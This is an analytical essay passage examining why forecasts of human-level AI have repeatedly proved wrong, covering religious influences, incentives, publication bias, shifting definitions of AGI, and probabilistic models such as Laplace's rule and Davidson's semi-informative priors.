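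Geraci (2010) uses Japan as a contrast in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature. There too, religion affected how people thought about robots, but it did not lead them to expect an escape from the body. This is reasonable evidence that religious traditions shape what people hope machines will do.

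The link to Jewish and Christian tradition is not evidence about dates. If that tradition made forecasters impatient, researchers from Asia should expect human-level AI later than North Americans do. But in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers from Asia expected it in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. Not everyone who builds robots shares the hope, either. When Geraci visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims before.

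In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asks why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has come true. He concedes that technological progress, unlike a vision, can at least be measured. The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and Geraci presents his comparison of these predictions to apocalyptic visions as important whether or not the predictions are accurate.

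### Careers, investors and publicity

Another old suspicion is that researchers pick dates that suit their careers. A date about twenty years away is near enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that they will have retired before it can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala saw some support for this in the number of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead. If the suspicion is right, people outside the field should favour that period less. Armstrong's later recount fits this, since researchers working on general AI named such dates far more often than outsiders did, although the gap could have other causes. The explanation fails for the newest forecasts, because anyone who names next year will soon have to answer for a wrong date.

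Company leaders also have investors to think about. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the event announcing Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him and argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the people trying to build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls the pattern "deep hype". A vague promise to transform civilisation in the distant future is almost impossible to check, so it can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which wears off when a product disappoints.

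His paper is theoretical. It examines what AI leaders have said but does not compare their forecasts with those of people who have nothing to sell. His theory also fits almost any date, because a distant date can't be checked for a long time and a near one makes investors afraid of missing out. It therefore doesn't explain why a leader would choose one over the other.

There is better evidence that forecasts bring rewards. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak when it was considering a programme of nanotechnology research, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of its spending. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found with money from Google and others. But Kurzweil named 2029 in 1999, before either success, so they can't be why he chose that year.

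A fairer test is to compare people with and without a financial stake. Company leaders have named earlier dates than independent experts, but they also see models that their companies have not released, so their dates could be earlier because of what they know. Some of their recent short-range forecasts have been more accurate than the experts'.

### Which forecasts people hear

A field can look more optimistic than it is even if every forecaster is honest. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People are more likely to publish views that will surprise others, and a danger ten years away seems more worth a book than one a century away. People who compile predictions may also record a claim that AI will arrive by some date but overlook a claim that it won't. The collection Armstrong and Sotala used included Kurzweil's side of the Turing test bet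 but left out Kapor's.

Suppose ten people each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 describe it, while the others have no reason to mention it. Readers therefore see predicted dates that average 2025, even though the average across all ten writers is 2050.

The real effect seems smaller than in this example, since published dates are at most about a decade earlier than survey dates. That comparison covers published statements in general, so it doesn't show how much journalists add to the effect by choosing the boldest ones. Dan Luu, who has examined futurists' records, found that poor predictors are often selective too, using a few past successes to promote their next predictions.

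### Misjudging one's own project

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. People imagine the steps going as intended and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. Armstrong and Sotala, citing psychological research, say that managers often estimate a project's length well when they are not directly involved in it.

If this explains the early dates, the people building general AI should be the most optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, their median date is about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. But futurists, who mostly aren't building anything, gave slightly earlier dates than the builders, though there were few futurists.

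People who think human-level AI is near may also be more likely to work on it, or those who work on it may know more than their colleagues. AI Impacts could not separate these possibilities. A survey could do so by asking students, before they choose a field and again some years later, when they expect human-level AI. If the students who became AGI researchers had already given dates two decades earlier than their classmates did, the planning fallacy would explain little of the difference.

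AGI researchers have a large influence on the published record. They made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the AI Impacts data, while people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists made only six.

### An error that makes forecasts too late

At least one well-known bias works in the opposite direction. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition, and most guessed far too low.

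The growth pattern a forecaster assumes can change the predicted date enormously. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has to grow a thousandfold to reach some threshold. It will get there in ten years. A forecaster who expects it to keep growing by last year's amount, which was half its present level, will predict about 2,000 years.

In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, in which most contributors thought a computer equal to the brain was centuries away at the earliest. By Geraci's account, Kurzweil attributes such doubts to a linear view of history. Edge's *McCorduck's Law* likewise calls linear projections of science and technology "almost always wrong", though this is a maxim rather than a finding.

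Misjudging exponential growth can't explain why Simon or Good was too early. It might explain some of the recent forecasts that were too low, but not all. The forecasters who underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 had expected it to more than triple in a year, so they were hardly assuming linear growth. The same bias could even make a forecast too early. If each step towards human-level AI takes twice as much work as the last, someone who underestimates how fast the work grows will expect to finish too soon.

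### When a success no longer counts

People can also move the goal by deciding that whatever a machine can do isn't intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked on this habit around 1970. In *CV*, he gives his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. By the 1980s this was a common complaint in the field. Garson, in *Quote*, a post to a mailing list on language, dates several versions of it, including a 1985 remark by the AI researchers Roger Schank and Larry Hunter that an AI idea somehow stops being AI once it becomes a useful system.

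If the definition keeps changing like this, forecasters can be right about one ability after another while the breakthrough still seems to lie ahead. People then count a forecast of "intelligent machines" as wrong even though the machines do what the forecaster had in mind.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments on part of this habit by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. About 800 people read an article, half of them about advances in AI and half about trees, and then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality. But they did not lower their ratings of logic or language, as the researchers had expected. Participants were rating what is essential to being human, which is not the same as being intelligent.

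Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. Early researchers hoped that a champion chess program would reveal how intelligence works in general. Deep Blue won without revealing this, which showed that chess was a weaker test than they had hoped. But changing definitions don't explain the most famous failed forecasts. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1980 they could not by any definition.

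People now also shift the definition the other way, to say that AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even with a fixed test, people can disagree about the result. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

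Academics also disagree about whether AGI is already here. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars in San Diego argued in *Nature* that it is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the real-world flexibility that the term has historically meant. Two people could therefore agree about everything the machine can do and still score the same forecast differently.

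### When "twenty years away" is the right answer

If human-level AI has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, the expected wait stays the same however long people have waited. If that chance is one in thirty, the probability that it has not arrived after *n* years is (29/30)^*n*. This is 51% after 20 years and 49% after 21, so the median wait is about 21 years. A careful forecaster would still predict a wait of about 21 years after decades of waiting, and would be surprised when the AI arrived.

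On the same assumption, the most likely single year for AI to arrive is always the next one, because it can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived before then.

This defence works only if the forecaster has good reason to think the rate is one in thirty. The table shows how surprising seventy years of failure would be at different rates.

| Chance each year | Median wait | Chance of 70 years without success |
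|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 years | 0.06% |
| 1 in 30 | 21 years | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 49% |
| 1 in 300 | 208 years | 79% |

If the chance of a breakthrough were one in ten each year, seventy years without one would be extremely unlikely, while at one in a hundred it would be about as likely as not. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate in 1956 should therefore have shifted towards lower rates as the years passed, and expected a longer wait.

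### What seventy years of failure imply

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the size of the change for someone who starts out knowing nothing. It treats every yearly chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. After *N* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + 2). If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, *N* is 70 and the chance is 1 in 72.

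The median wait under this rule is *N* + 1, or 71 years. Each year of failure makes the wait a year longer, so the predicted date moves two years later every year. Turchi described this pattern in fusion.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), explains why the rule is a poor guide to AI. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of success within one year and 91% within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected such odds.

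Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a more sensible first-year chance, 1/*X*. After *n* failures, the simplest version of his model gives

chance of success next year = 1/(*X* + *n*).

He estimated *X* from comparisons with other technologies, including 11 major scientific and technical goals that took a median of 75 years to reach. These comparisons were loose, and he settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. Seventy years of failure then lower the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a fall of less than a fifth. The chance is low mainly because it started low, so anyone who cites the long record of failure as proof that AI is far off is relying mostly on an opinion about how hard the problem looked in 1956.

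Years are also a crude measure of how hard people have tried. If the number of researchers doubles every seven years, about as much research was done in the last seven years as in all the years before. Davidson built versions in which each attempt is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the years ahead contained many more attempts than counting by years would give. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036.

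| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Combining the versions, and allowing some chance that human-level AI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the model useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was. Davidson answers that the trials need not be taken literally. A forecaster can instead choose a probability of success for the first twenty years, and the results hardly depend on how finely the forecaster divides those years into trials.

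A more serious limit is that Davidson deliberately built the model to ignore how close researchers have come. It uses only the effort made so far and the fact that nobody has succeeded. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from human level. Now that AI is proving famous theorems and speeding up AI research, this probably makes the figures too low.

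### How much old false alarms should count

We can use Bayes' rule to combine past failed forecasts with new evidence. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and forecasters then announce that it is near because computing power is rising. Suppose also that they made such announcements in nine of the last ten decades in which it wasn't near, and that they would be just as likely to make them if it were. The announcement is then no evidence either way, so the chance stays at 10%.

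Now suppose somebody measures a large speed-up in AI research caused by AI itself. We judge the chance of seeing this to be 60% if human-level AI is within ten years and 10% if it is not. Because the evidence is six times as likely in the first case, the odds of human-level AI within ten years rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or from a 10% chance to 40%. The old false alarms don't affect this calculation, because they concern how often forecasts based on computing power are wrong, and this is a different kind of evidence.

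But the new measurement might share a fault with the old forecasts, such as treating success on neat, checkable problems as a sign of general ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a fault, and that the fault would make the speed-up as likely when human-level AI is far off as when it is near. The chance of seeing the speed-up when AI is far off then rises from 10% to 35%, halfway to the 60% chance when AI is near. The speed-up is now only 1.7 times as likely if AI is near, so seeing it raises the probability that AI is near from 10% to 16%, instead of to 40%. If we were certain of the fault, that probability would stay at 10%.

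The numbers are invented to illustrate a real disagreement. Researchers around 1960 saw programs prove geometry theorems and play board games, and expected the rest of human thought to follow. Those tasks had clear answers, as do most of the tasks behind METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Unlike the programs of 1960, however, today's models do much of the work of designing their successors, though they still need people for the most important parts.
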